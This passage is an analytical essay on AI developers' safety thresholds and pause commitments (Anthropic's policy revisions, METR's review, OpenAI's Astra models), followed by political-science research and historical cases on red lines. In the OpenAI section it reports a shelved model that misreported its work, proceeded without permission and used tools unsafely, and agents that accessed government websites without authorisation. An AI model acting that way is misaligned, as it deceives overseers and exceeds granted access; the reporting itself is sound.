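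The doubling was still hard to measure after its meaning was settled. In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, but was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One of its measures was the share of past technical problems at Anthropic that a model could diagnose. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent, up from a previous best of 54.8. Anthropic thinks 85 per cent would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. On Anthropic's general index of capability, the same model was only about a month's progress ahead, so its improvement looks large on one measure and small on the other.

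METR then investigated with extensive access to private data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The limit is also 2, so this estimate matches the hardest case in the worked example, a model exactly at the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) went further after reading METR's findings, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

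Anthropic declared the threshold met in November. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the declaration was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

Anthropic meant the doubling as an early warning. It most fears growth in effective compute of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The bottom of that range is only a little above three times the normal rate, because by the arithmetic that makes a doubling 81-fold growth, a tripling is 729-fold. METR's range for the current speed reaches three times the normal rate. With measurements this uncertain, a company that waits until it is sure of a doubling could lose most of its warning time.

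Outsiders are less able than METR or Anthropic to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. The threshold contains a number and has had one meaning since April, but outsiders cannot apply it without Anthropic's data.

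### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Other developers besides Anthropic also act before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. According to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), several big developers have released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold, and it used the same "cannot rule out" reasoning about Astra's cyber capabilities in 2026. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to trigger a response even earlier. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards, although it judged the model to be below the critical level.

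Adding safeguards before the evidence is conclusive is sensible when the danger is large and the safeguards are not too burdensome. Filters for dangerous biology take months to build, so a company that waits for a conclusive trial will probably have nothing ready when the result arrives. Anthropic reports that it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. They obstruct some legitimate work, so Anthropic lets vetted users bypass the filters, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. That burden is tolerable even if the alarm proves false. Halting development would do a company far more harm, so it has a stronger reason to want proof first.

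A company can reduce this problem by requiring less evidence for easy responses than for burdensome ones. In the worked example, it might add filters at a score of 40 and stop development at 50. It would still fail to stop development for half the models exactly at the limit, but those models would have filters.

When a company acts early, outsiders who know only that it has acted also learn less about the model. If the company acts at 50, a model truly at the limit is about 22 times as likely to trigger action as a model at 40. If it acts at 40, a model at the limit is only about twice as likely to do so. Acting at 40 catches nearly every dangerous model, but the announcement is only weak evidence that any particular model is dangerous.

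Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had reached a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. In February 2026 it wrote that its uncertainty about whether models had reached thresholds instead "translates into a weak external case" for action. Companies could strengthen that case somewhat by publishing the scores and margins of error behind each decision, so that others could apply a stricter or looser threshold. But that would address only the error in the measurements. A legislator who read that Opus 4 had scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13, would still have to decide whether a good written plan brings anyone much closer to a weapon, and experts disagree about that.

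## How the cost of a pause affects the decision to declare a threshold crossed

If a company has promised to halt development when a model crosses a threshold, declaring the threshold crossed would cost it much more than adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 cost Anthropic. Its leaders therefore have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The company also controls most of the evidence, and when that evidence is ambiguous, it can often reach either conclusion in good faith.

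### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a company's leaders privately think that a model has crossed a threshold. If they declare it, the company must carry out the promised response, at cost R. If they say nothing, there is a chance, p, that outsiders find out, and the company then pays a penalty, F, through lost trust, lawsuits or tighter regulation. Silence also means going without the response, so the model may do harm that the response would have prevented. Let H be the value the leaders place on avoiding that harm. Declaring is the cheaper choice only if

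R < pF + H.

Suppose a pause costs 100, the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the penalty is 200 and the leaders value the harm a pause would avoid at 30. The expected cost of silence is then 0.2 × 200 + 30 = 70, which is less than 100, so the company stays silent. If the pause cost only 50, the company would declare the threshold crossed.

A company can usually avoid declaring a threshold crossed without lying. Staff can run one more test, or choose the more comfortable of two defensible readings of the results. In practice, p is the chance that outsiders conclude the company should have declared, and a vague trigger keeps it low. In the example, if p is 5 per cent, silence costs only 40, and the company wouldn't declare even if the response cost 50. A precise trigger raises p because outsiders can apply it themselves, and the company would declare and pause once p passed 35 per cent.

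A severe response has the opposite effect, because the company loses more by admitting that it has crossed the threshold. A pause might in theory prevent all of the harm, but it prevents none if the company never declares. Filters that cost 50 and prevent most of the harm would do more good, since the company would use them. Leaders who expect rivals to build the same model anyway may also think that a pause would prevent very little harm. If they put H at zero, they will declare only when the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent.

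The company can also rewrite its policy before it declares the threshold crossed. It then avoids the pause, but loses some trust and still bears the harm. The table shows the total cost of each choice, first with the loss of trust set at 25 and then at 80.

| Chance of exposure | Declare and pause | Stay silent | Rewrite (25) | Rewrite (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 70 | 55 | 110 |
| 50% | 100 | 130 | 55 | 110 |

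A company that can rewrite its commitment with little harm to itself will do so whether the trigger is vague or precise. If rewriting would do it a lot of harm, the company stays silent under a vague trigger and pauses under a precise one. A precise trigger therefore makes a company more honest only if rewriting the commitment would do the company a lot of harm.

The numbers in this calculation are invented, and leaders who care about honesty for its own sake will sometimes declare a threshold crossed even when, by the calculation, they would do better not to. The calculation also treats the company as one person, although an employee who disagrees can leak. But Anthropic's record fits the calculation fairly well.

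### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels with matching safeguards, and promised to pause if it could not have the next level's safeguards ready in time. GovAI notes that Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. The original policy included a narrow exception under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The promise was easy to make because none of Anthropic's models was yet near a level that would have forced a long pause.

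In October 2024 Anthropic published the second version of its safety policy and reported its own shortfalls, including a three-day delay in testing and a missing safety buffer. Admitting these had little consequence for the company, since neither obliged it to stop anything. The new version relaxed the testing rules and widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the American government to act.

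In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 security standard first applied, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky, who had begun pushing for a complete rewrite that February, thinks Anthropic could not realistically have stopped such insiders in the time available. He also thinks it probably met the narrower standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Under the narrower standard, Anthropic could activate the safeguards and release Opus 4 on the same day, whereas the stricter one might have forced it to delay the model or admit a breach.

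Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved the most expensive future ones, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed its lower threshold for AI research, which it had judged earlier that month that Opus 4.6 was still below. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

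In place of its old commitments, Anthropic promised to publish regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "ambitious but achievable". The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Anthropic's upper threshold for AI research allows a rough test of the incentive. Anthropic kept the threshold, a dramatic acceleration of progress, but attached a much lighter response to it. Under the old policy, people generally took this threshold to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap. Less than nine months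 after separating the threshold from the pause, Anthropic declared it met, based on a forecast.

The calculation predicts this when R falls. But this is only one case, and other things changed over those months. AI research sped up, Anthropic reworded the threshold twice, and METR investigated with access to private data, which raised the chance that outsiders would contradict a denial. Still, it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have declared the threshold crossed so readily, based on a forecast and while judging that its newest model was below it, if the declaration had obliged it to stop training for years.

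### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky describes the same incentive from inside Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds for biological weapons and AI research within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed either one could have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would have done the public little good, because the evidence would not have persuaded anyone else to slow down. This created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track.

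Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. Such pressure could act on choices like the one in the Opus 4.6 survey, where Anthropic went back only to the staff whose answers implied more risk. Nothing shows that the pressure influenced that choice, and the response to that threshold was a written case rather than a pause. But a company can tilt an assessment through many small decisions of this kind without anyone noticing, including the people who make them.

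This testimony deserves weight because it embarrasses the company, but it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted, which isn't the only way to address the problem. If the people who assess a model are under pressure because finding it dangerous would hurt the company, the company can reduce the consequences of that finding, as Anthropic did. It could also keep the consequences and let someone who isn't affected by them decide whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review only for models far more capable than today's, and only if the company has heavily redacted its report. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that external review is untested and gives the reviewer a lot of power over the company's reputation, but he says the requirement should ideally apply somewhat earlier.

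Anthropic can now be more candid about danger because declaring a threshold crossed has fewer consequences, but this has a drawback too. GovAI doubts that reporting an unacceptable risk and then justifying the model's release anyway would provoke the same reaction as a pause. Such a warning is still better than a dishonest reassurance, but it doesn't reduce the risk unless someone acts on it.

### Whether achievable targets get more done

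Karnofsky also argues that a drastic requirement can produce less safety work than a modest one. His main evidence is the filters that made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. Besides building the filters, Anthropic needed other teams to fit them into its products, keep them fast and cheap, and deal with customers whose legitimate questions were blocked. Partners who sell the models on their own platforms had to run the filters too. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about which risks mattered. A public goal backed by a senior official gave them a reason to cooperate.

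The next level of safeguards had no such effect. Karnofsky recalls that the goals felt daunting and abstract. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, where aiming for a personal record produces a faster time than aiming for the world record.

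Anthropic built its Roadmap on this theory. Before adding a goal, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought the goal was feasible. If they miss the goal, they can expect public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Karnofsky accepts that these consequences are a weaker incentive than a possible halt to training, but he expects more specific and realistic goals to make up for the difference.

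Anthropic developed the filters while its policy still required a pause without them, so their success doesn't establish whether staff were motivated by an achievable public goal or by the need to avoid a pause. Karnofsky argues, plausibly, that it was the goal, since staff never sacrificed everything else to meet it. The Roadmap will provide a better test because missing its goals doesn't trigger a pause.

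Achievable targets can also be too low. The security needed to keep a model's weights from a hostile state doesn't depend on what a company can achieve in a few months. By Karnofsky's own account, the version of the ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic could reach was not very ambitious. What is achievable also depends partly on a company's own hiring and spending. If it neglects security for two years, strong security really will be out of reach when it develops a dangerous model.

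Karnofsky does not claim that the new policy would constrain a company that doesn't care about safety. Nothing in it forces the Risk Reports or the Roadmap to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare what different companies publish and that the weaker companies will feel pressure to improve, but there is little to compare until other companies publish similar documents.

### What people had relied on

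Many people outside Anthropic had seen the pause as a promise, and some were angry when the company removed it. One long-standing critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. When the critic complained about other conduct, employees pointed to the RSP as the explicit commitment people should hold the company to. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the commitment to pause at a given level of danger.

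A more basic objection is that Anthropic could always change the policy, so it had never committed itself to pausing. On this view, whether Anthropic paused would depend less on the capability thresholds than on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea when the time came. If they didn't, they would change the text, so the policy would make no difference to what they did.

Karnofsky replies that the goal was always to prepare the way for regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never central to the plan. He says an untested kind of policy was bound to change fundamentally. He accepts that there is probably some truth in the complaints about reliance, but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He answers the objection that the text can be changed at will by saying that the rewrite took about a year of difficult work. He wants people to judge each revision on its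 merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is wrong.

Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie primer described promises to delay development, but also suggested an escape clause in case a company that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. A careful reader could have found this exception, and Anthropic's own policy had one too. But GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Anthropic bears most of the responsibility for the misunderstanding, because its staff described the policy as a way for the company to bind itself, while the policy put the exception in a footnote.

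A promise that can be revised can still bind a company. The RSP changed what Anthropic built, and rewriting it took a year of argument and lost the company some people's trust. But critics who say such a promise binds no one are largely right about the pause itself. A pause that could have lasted for years would have harmed Anthropic far more than a rewrite, so the RSP was weakest on the commitment people most wanted to rely on.

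Karnofsky would like somewhat less friction for future revisions. That would make it easier to correct mistakes, such as the old three-month testing schedule, but also to escape a commitment that has become inconvenient, because the same procedure governs both kinds of change. A company could treat them differently by making it harder to loosen a response than to improve a test.

### Three ways out of an expensive promise

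GovAI compares the choices Anthropic had once it doubted that it could have the required safeguards ready.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused. Other developers would then have moved ahead, and Anthropic believed it would have lost its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause when it needed to. That would have preserved the strict wording for a while, but it would also have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger from its rivals' models, even if they added a lot. Karnofsky also objected to waiting because he expected that nobody would respond when Anthropic used the clause, though some people imagined that it would alarm the public and lead to action. He thought other companies would learn that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

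Anthropic instead dropped its promise to pause, explained why and added new measures. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. After closer study, GovAI came to prefer the change to the alternatives, because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause.

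The preference depends heavily on how likely it was that Anthropic would have kept its word. If there was a fair chance, the old promise gave some protection, even though it distorted risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders knew far better than outsiders how large that chance was, and they were also the people who wanted the change.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic could have replaced a potentially endless pause with a shorter but still mandatory response, such as a fixed delay before release. That would be like cutting the cost from 100 to 50 in the calculation at the start. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay in November 2026 suggests that it could have accepted a delay of about this size. GovAI lists other unconditional commitments Anthropic could have made, including minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals and board approval before it deploys models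 above a certain level. These would be small enough to keep under pressure and simple enough for outsiders to check, if the company published the figures.

GovAI also worried that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Six weeks after version 3.0 appeared, Meta announced the framework in which it dropped the words "we will stop development". The timing fits GovAI's concern but is not evidence that Meta was following Anthropic.

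### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest threshold for cyberattacks, and then shelved a later one for different reasons.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). It gave two main reasons: early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. The threshold therefore contributed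 to the slowdown, but nobody outside the company can say whether it would have been enough without the incident.

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, meaning it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work.

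Even OpenAI's highest threshold did not stop the release. It required stronger safeguards, which OpenAI believed it had. By 1 September OpenAI had already done the work for many of them, so declaring the threshold crossed added little extra work. OpenAI deserves some credit for its earlier warning in August, though, when it still had most of the work to do.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but cancelled the release on 28 September (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor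 about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Neither fault is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the categories assessed under the framework: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception and obedience to restrictions in its alignment chapter, which is separate from its preparedness chapter. OpenAI also reserves the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a model that misreports its work does far less harm than that.

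Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which Beaumont (2026) also reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On the public evidence, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of a judgement rather than a written threshold. OpenAI may have an unpublished internal pass mark for honesty, in which case its staff followed a rule that outsiders couldn't see. The framework may also have mattered indirectly, because the previous Astra model was already at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and a model with those abilities is harder to make safe if it also goes beyond its instructions. But OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

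This is evidence in favour of discretion, because OpenAI held back a model over a danger that its written thresholds did not cover. The company had written in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. If its staff had regarded the framework as a complete list of reasons to hold a model back, they might have released this one.

The case is weaker evidence of whether a company relying on judgement would still hold back a model when doing so is very expensive. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. It lost a few weeks of sales of an improved model rather than its place in the industry. A model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions would also have hurt OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI would have borne much of that harm itself, through complaints and cancelled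 contracts, whereas most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on others.

The chance of exposure was also high, because millions of users would soon have noticed a model that misled them. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. In the terms of the calculation, R was fairly low while p, F and H were all fairly high, and a company in that position doesn't need a written threshold to make it stop.

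A week before it cancelled the release, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models again, saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". As with Amodei's promise to extend Anthropic's delay, outsiders could see when the pause began but could not judge when it should end. They also cannot judge whether a model meets the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. One way to make that bar checkable would be to turn Jain's comparison into a rule that no new model may be less honest, or more inclined to exceed its instructions, than the model it replaces. OpenAI already publishes tests of both, and it would probably admit to a breach because fixing one would usually take only a few more weeks of training.

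## What follows when a stated red line is crossed

In the calculations so far, a company kept a promise only if the penalty for breaking it was larger than the cost of keeping it, and the size of that penalty was invented. Political scientists have spent three decades trying to measure a similar penalty, the one national leaders face at home when they make a public threat and don't carry it out.

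### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

Governments in a dispute have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight, so their rivals discount what they say. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) explained how a threat could still be believable. He modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, which Fearon called an audience cost, and this loss grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

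Suppose that conceding an island would leave a president 20 points worse off and fighting for it would leave him or her 35 points worse off. The president would rather concede, and a rival who knows this will take the island. Now suppose the president first promises on television to defend it, and breaking that promise would add another 20 points of harm. Conceding is now worse than fighting, by 40 points to 35, so a rival who understands this stays away. Strategists call this tying one's hands, because the president gains by giving up an option.

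A threat can also be some evidence that a leader already intended to fight, because a president who never meant to would be reluctant to risk the extra 20. But both leaders may commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, and then neither can retreat.

Vague wording weakens the effect. If voters can't agree on whether the president has broken a promise, the president may lose only 10 by breaking it. The total loss from conceding is then 30, so the president concedes.

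### Measuring the penalty

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid threats they might have to abandon. In 2007 Michael Tomz avoided this problem with an experiment on more than 1,000 American adults, who read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. Because America stayed out in both versions, any difference in approval could be attributed to the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made the threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent pointed to the president saying one thing and doing another.

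Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that the penalty for backing down in Tomz's experiment was larger if fighting had begun, but not if the president had only made a show of force. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders prove their resolve by raising the penalty step by step before any fighting. Trager and Vavreck's own experiment fit the model better, since it found that presidents could change the size of the penalty through rhetoric alone.

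In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, some people read that the president had backed down after receiving new information. Of these, 39 per cent approved, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that the president had stayed out from the start. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but there was no longer any sign of a penalty for backing down.

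*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), the most useful experiment for thinking about companies, also tested the opposite kind of broken promise, in which a president says the country will stay out of a war and then joins it. The experiment randomly assigned 2,226 Americans, recruited online, to one of six versions of the invasion story.

| What the president first said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
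|---|---|---|---|
| America will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| America will send forces if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| America will send forces if the attack continues | Sent forces | 53% | Not tested |
| America will stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |

A president who failed to carry out a threat lost 22 points in popularity, and one who broke a promise to stay out lost 12. With new information, the president who backed down from the threat was more popular than one who had never made a threat, and the president who broke the promise was about as popular as one who had kept it.

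The broken promise drew less disapproval than the broken threat. One explanation that Levy and colleagues offer, but did not test, is that the threat named its trigger ("if the attack continued") and the promise did not. People may have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", and so seen less of a contradiction. If that is right, breaking a promise draws more disapproval when its wording is precise.

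The result for new information probably exaggerates how easily a leader can escape the penalty. Participants read as fact that the president had new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. A later version tested the two separately, and each reduced the penalty. In real life, an opposition party would call the information old and find experts who disagreed. Still, *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports a consistent pattern, in which Americans of both parties penalised President Trump for empty threats but a stated justification reduced the penalty.

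### Empty threats in real crises

The historical record gives the theory much less support. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for leaders who had suffered for making an empty threat in crises since 1945. They chose the cases that should have suited the theory best and still found hardly any such leaders.

They found first that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory requires. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises had found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" but left the time, place and nature of the response open. This let them learn about the other side without committing themselves to war. It also let them claim afterwards that the opponent had done something slightly different from what they had forbidden, or that a boycott had carried out the threat.

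Britain and France made a clear threat in 1956, after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. On 30 October they gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull their forces back ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. If either country refused, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance". Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but under American financial pressure they declared a ceasefire on 6 November and began to withdraw.

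A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of Britons agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis, although by the logic of audience costs he should have suffered badly. Only 34 per cent had favoured an ultimatum backed by troops in September, so most people were getting the policy they preferred. Eden resigned in January. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to ill health, although some of his party's hawks may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election, and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, became more popular.

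President Carter suffered politically after failing to free the American hostages in Iran in 1980. But 58 per cent of Americans already wanted stronger action that January, three months before his firmest threats. They thought his policy was weak, and probably would have thought so even if he had made no threats.

Supporters of the theory reply that the heaviest penalties never occur because leaders avoid them. This explanation is incomplete, since leaders do sometimes make clear threats and abandon them, as Eden did. The surveys and the history are fairly consistent if people dislike inconsistency but care more about the policy itself. A survey emphasizes the broken promise and leaves out most other considerations, while in a real crisis people also have views on whether the war is worth fighting.

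### Syria, 2012–13

President Obama set the most famous red line of recent times, over Syria's civil war, while answering a reporter's question on 20 August 2012. He said that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this "would change my calculus". He also spoke of "enormous consequences".

Taken literally, this statement was very loose. It gave no amount beyond "a whole bunch", it covered moving the weapons as well as using them, and it said the president's calculus would change without committing him to an air strike. This looseness affected the first response. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It said that this had changed the president's calculus and that he would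 give the rebels more support.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other estimates were in the hundreds. By then almost everyone had reduced Obama's remarks to a promise to attack if Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used chemical weapons. Obama tried to loosen it by saying "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line", but he persuaded few people.

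Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against taking part. On 31 August he announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea at once. Within a week the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove them. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which had left the country by the end of June 2014.

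So the threat had an effect even though it was not carried out. Assad had little apparent reason to surrender the stockpile unless he feared air strikes, which would probably have destroyed much less of it. Someone who has just crossed a line doesn't know whether they will be punished, and a government can use that fear to bargain for a short time.

The deal did not end Syria's chemical attacks, and inspectors were never able to confirm that Syria had declared everything. Syrian forces soon dropped chlorine, which the deal had not removed because it has so many civilian uses. In April 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Within days, President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved. Syrian forces still used chlorine in Douma a year later, so punishing a breach did not end the attacks either, although one limited strike is a weak test of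 enforcement.

Obama may not have incurred an audience cost. In polls before the deal, more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, so like Eden he had backed away from something his public did not want. The lasting criticism came from politicians, foreign-policy experts and some allied governments, who cared more about the credibility of American threats in general.

The episode also shows that vague wording may not protect a speaker much. Obama had left himself plenty of room, but people remembered the phrase "red line" and filled in the trigger and the response themselves. Similarly, people heard that Anthropic would pause but not about the exception in a footnote.

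### The French line across Chad

France warned Libya to stay out of Chad, a former French colony, in 1980, in 1983 and before a Libyan attack in early 1986. It deployed combat troops to back the warning only in 1983, so the case allows a comparison between warnings with and without troops behind them. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack, 2018) reconstructs the sequence.

In December 1980, Libyan troops and their Chadian allies were closing in on N'Djamena, Chad's capital. France publicly warned Libya, put three battalions of paratroopers on alert and leaked plans to send them. Libya replied with conciliatory words but kept advancing, and the city fell three days later.

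Libya pulled out of Chad in 1981 but returned in the summer of 1983, bombing government positions in the north and flying some 11,000 soldiers to the border strip it had annexed. On 5 August France's defence minister was still calling the conflict a civil war, but on the night of 10 August France began sending troops. Within a fortnight about 1,500 were in small outposts along the 15th parallel, across the main routes to the capital. On 15 August President Mitterrand's envoy, Roland Dumas, told the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, that France would treat any Libyan advance south of the line as a cause for war, and that the French would not attack northwards. Mitterrand said publicly that French troops would strike back if anyone attacked them.

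This was about as precise as a red line can be, because it was a line of latitude and Libya knew both what would start a war and what wouldn't. Libyan ground forces stayed away from the French for the rest of the operation, even though they outnumbered them by about eight to one at the peak. The bombing had stopped by 12 August, three days before Dumas explained the line to Qaddafi, which suggests that the presence of French soldiers mattered more than his explanation.

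In January 1984, a column of Chadian rebels armed by Libya crossed France's red line. It moved south along the border with Niger, avoided the French and overran a Chadian outpost near Ziguey. French aircraft found and destroyed the column, but a missile brought down one of them and killed its pilot. France blamed Libya, though it avoided saying whether any Libyans had taken part. It then moved the line 100 kilometres north, to the 16th parallel, sent seven more combat aircraft and declared that it would attack hostile troops in the new zone. This response left France's opponent worse off than before the breach, without starting a war over one outpost. Neither Libya nor the rebels tested the line again during that deployment.

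By stopping at the 15th parallel, France in effect left northern Chad to Libya. In September 1984 both sides agreed to withdraw. France had left by November, but several thousand Libyan troops stayed. France continued to issue warnings, but Libya attacked again in early 1986.

Slack concludes that France's warnings failed without troops on the ground and worked with them, because killing French soldiers would have made it politically impossible for France to do nothing. The three episodes differed in other ways. The 1980 warning came when Libya was days from victory and few threats would have worked. But in 1986 France had a recent record of enforcing its line, and that record didn't deter Libya once the soldiers had left.

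### Acheson's perimeter

People can also infer from a precise line what lies outside it. On 12 January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines. South Korea was outside it. Acheson said nobody could guarantee other areas against attack, and that if one came, the people attacked should resist first and then rely on "the entire civilized world" under the United Nations Charter.

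North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Within a week President Truman had committed American air, naval and ground forces. Critics have accused Acheson ever since of inviting the invasion, and his speech became the standard example of what happens when a government leaves a country outside its stated defensive line.

Historians doubt that Acheson's speech had much effect. General Douglas MacArthur had already described a similar perimeter to a journalist in 1949, and the United States had withdrawn its combat troops from Korea that June. North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had been asking Stalin for permission to invade since long before the speech. The best evidence for Acheson's critics is that Stalin signaled his willingness to help on 30 January, less than three weeks after the speech. But when Stalin discussed the plan with Kim that spring, he stressed the Communist victory in China,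 his new alliance with Beijing and the Soviet atomic bomb. The historian James Matray, who re-examined the episode using Soviet documents, concluded that Acheson's words had almost no influence on the planning.

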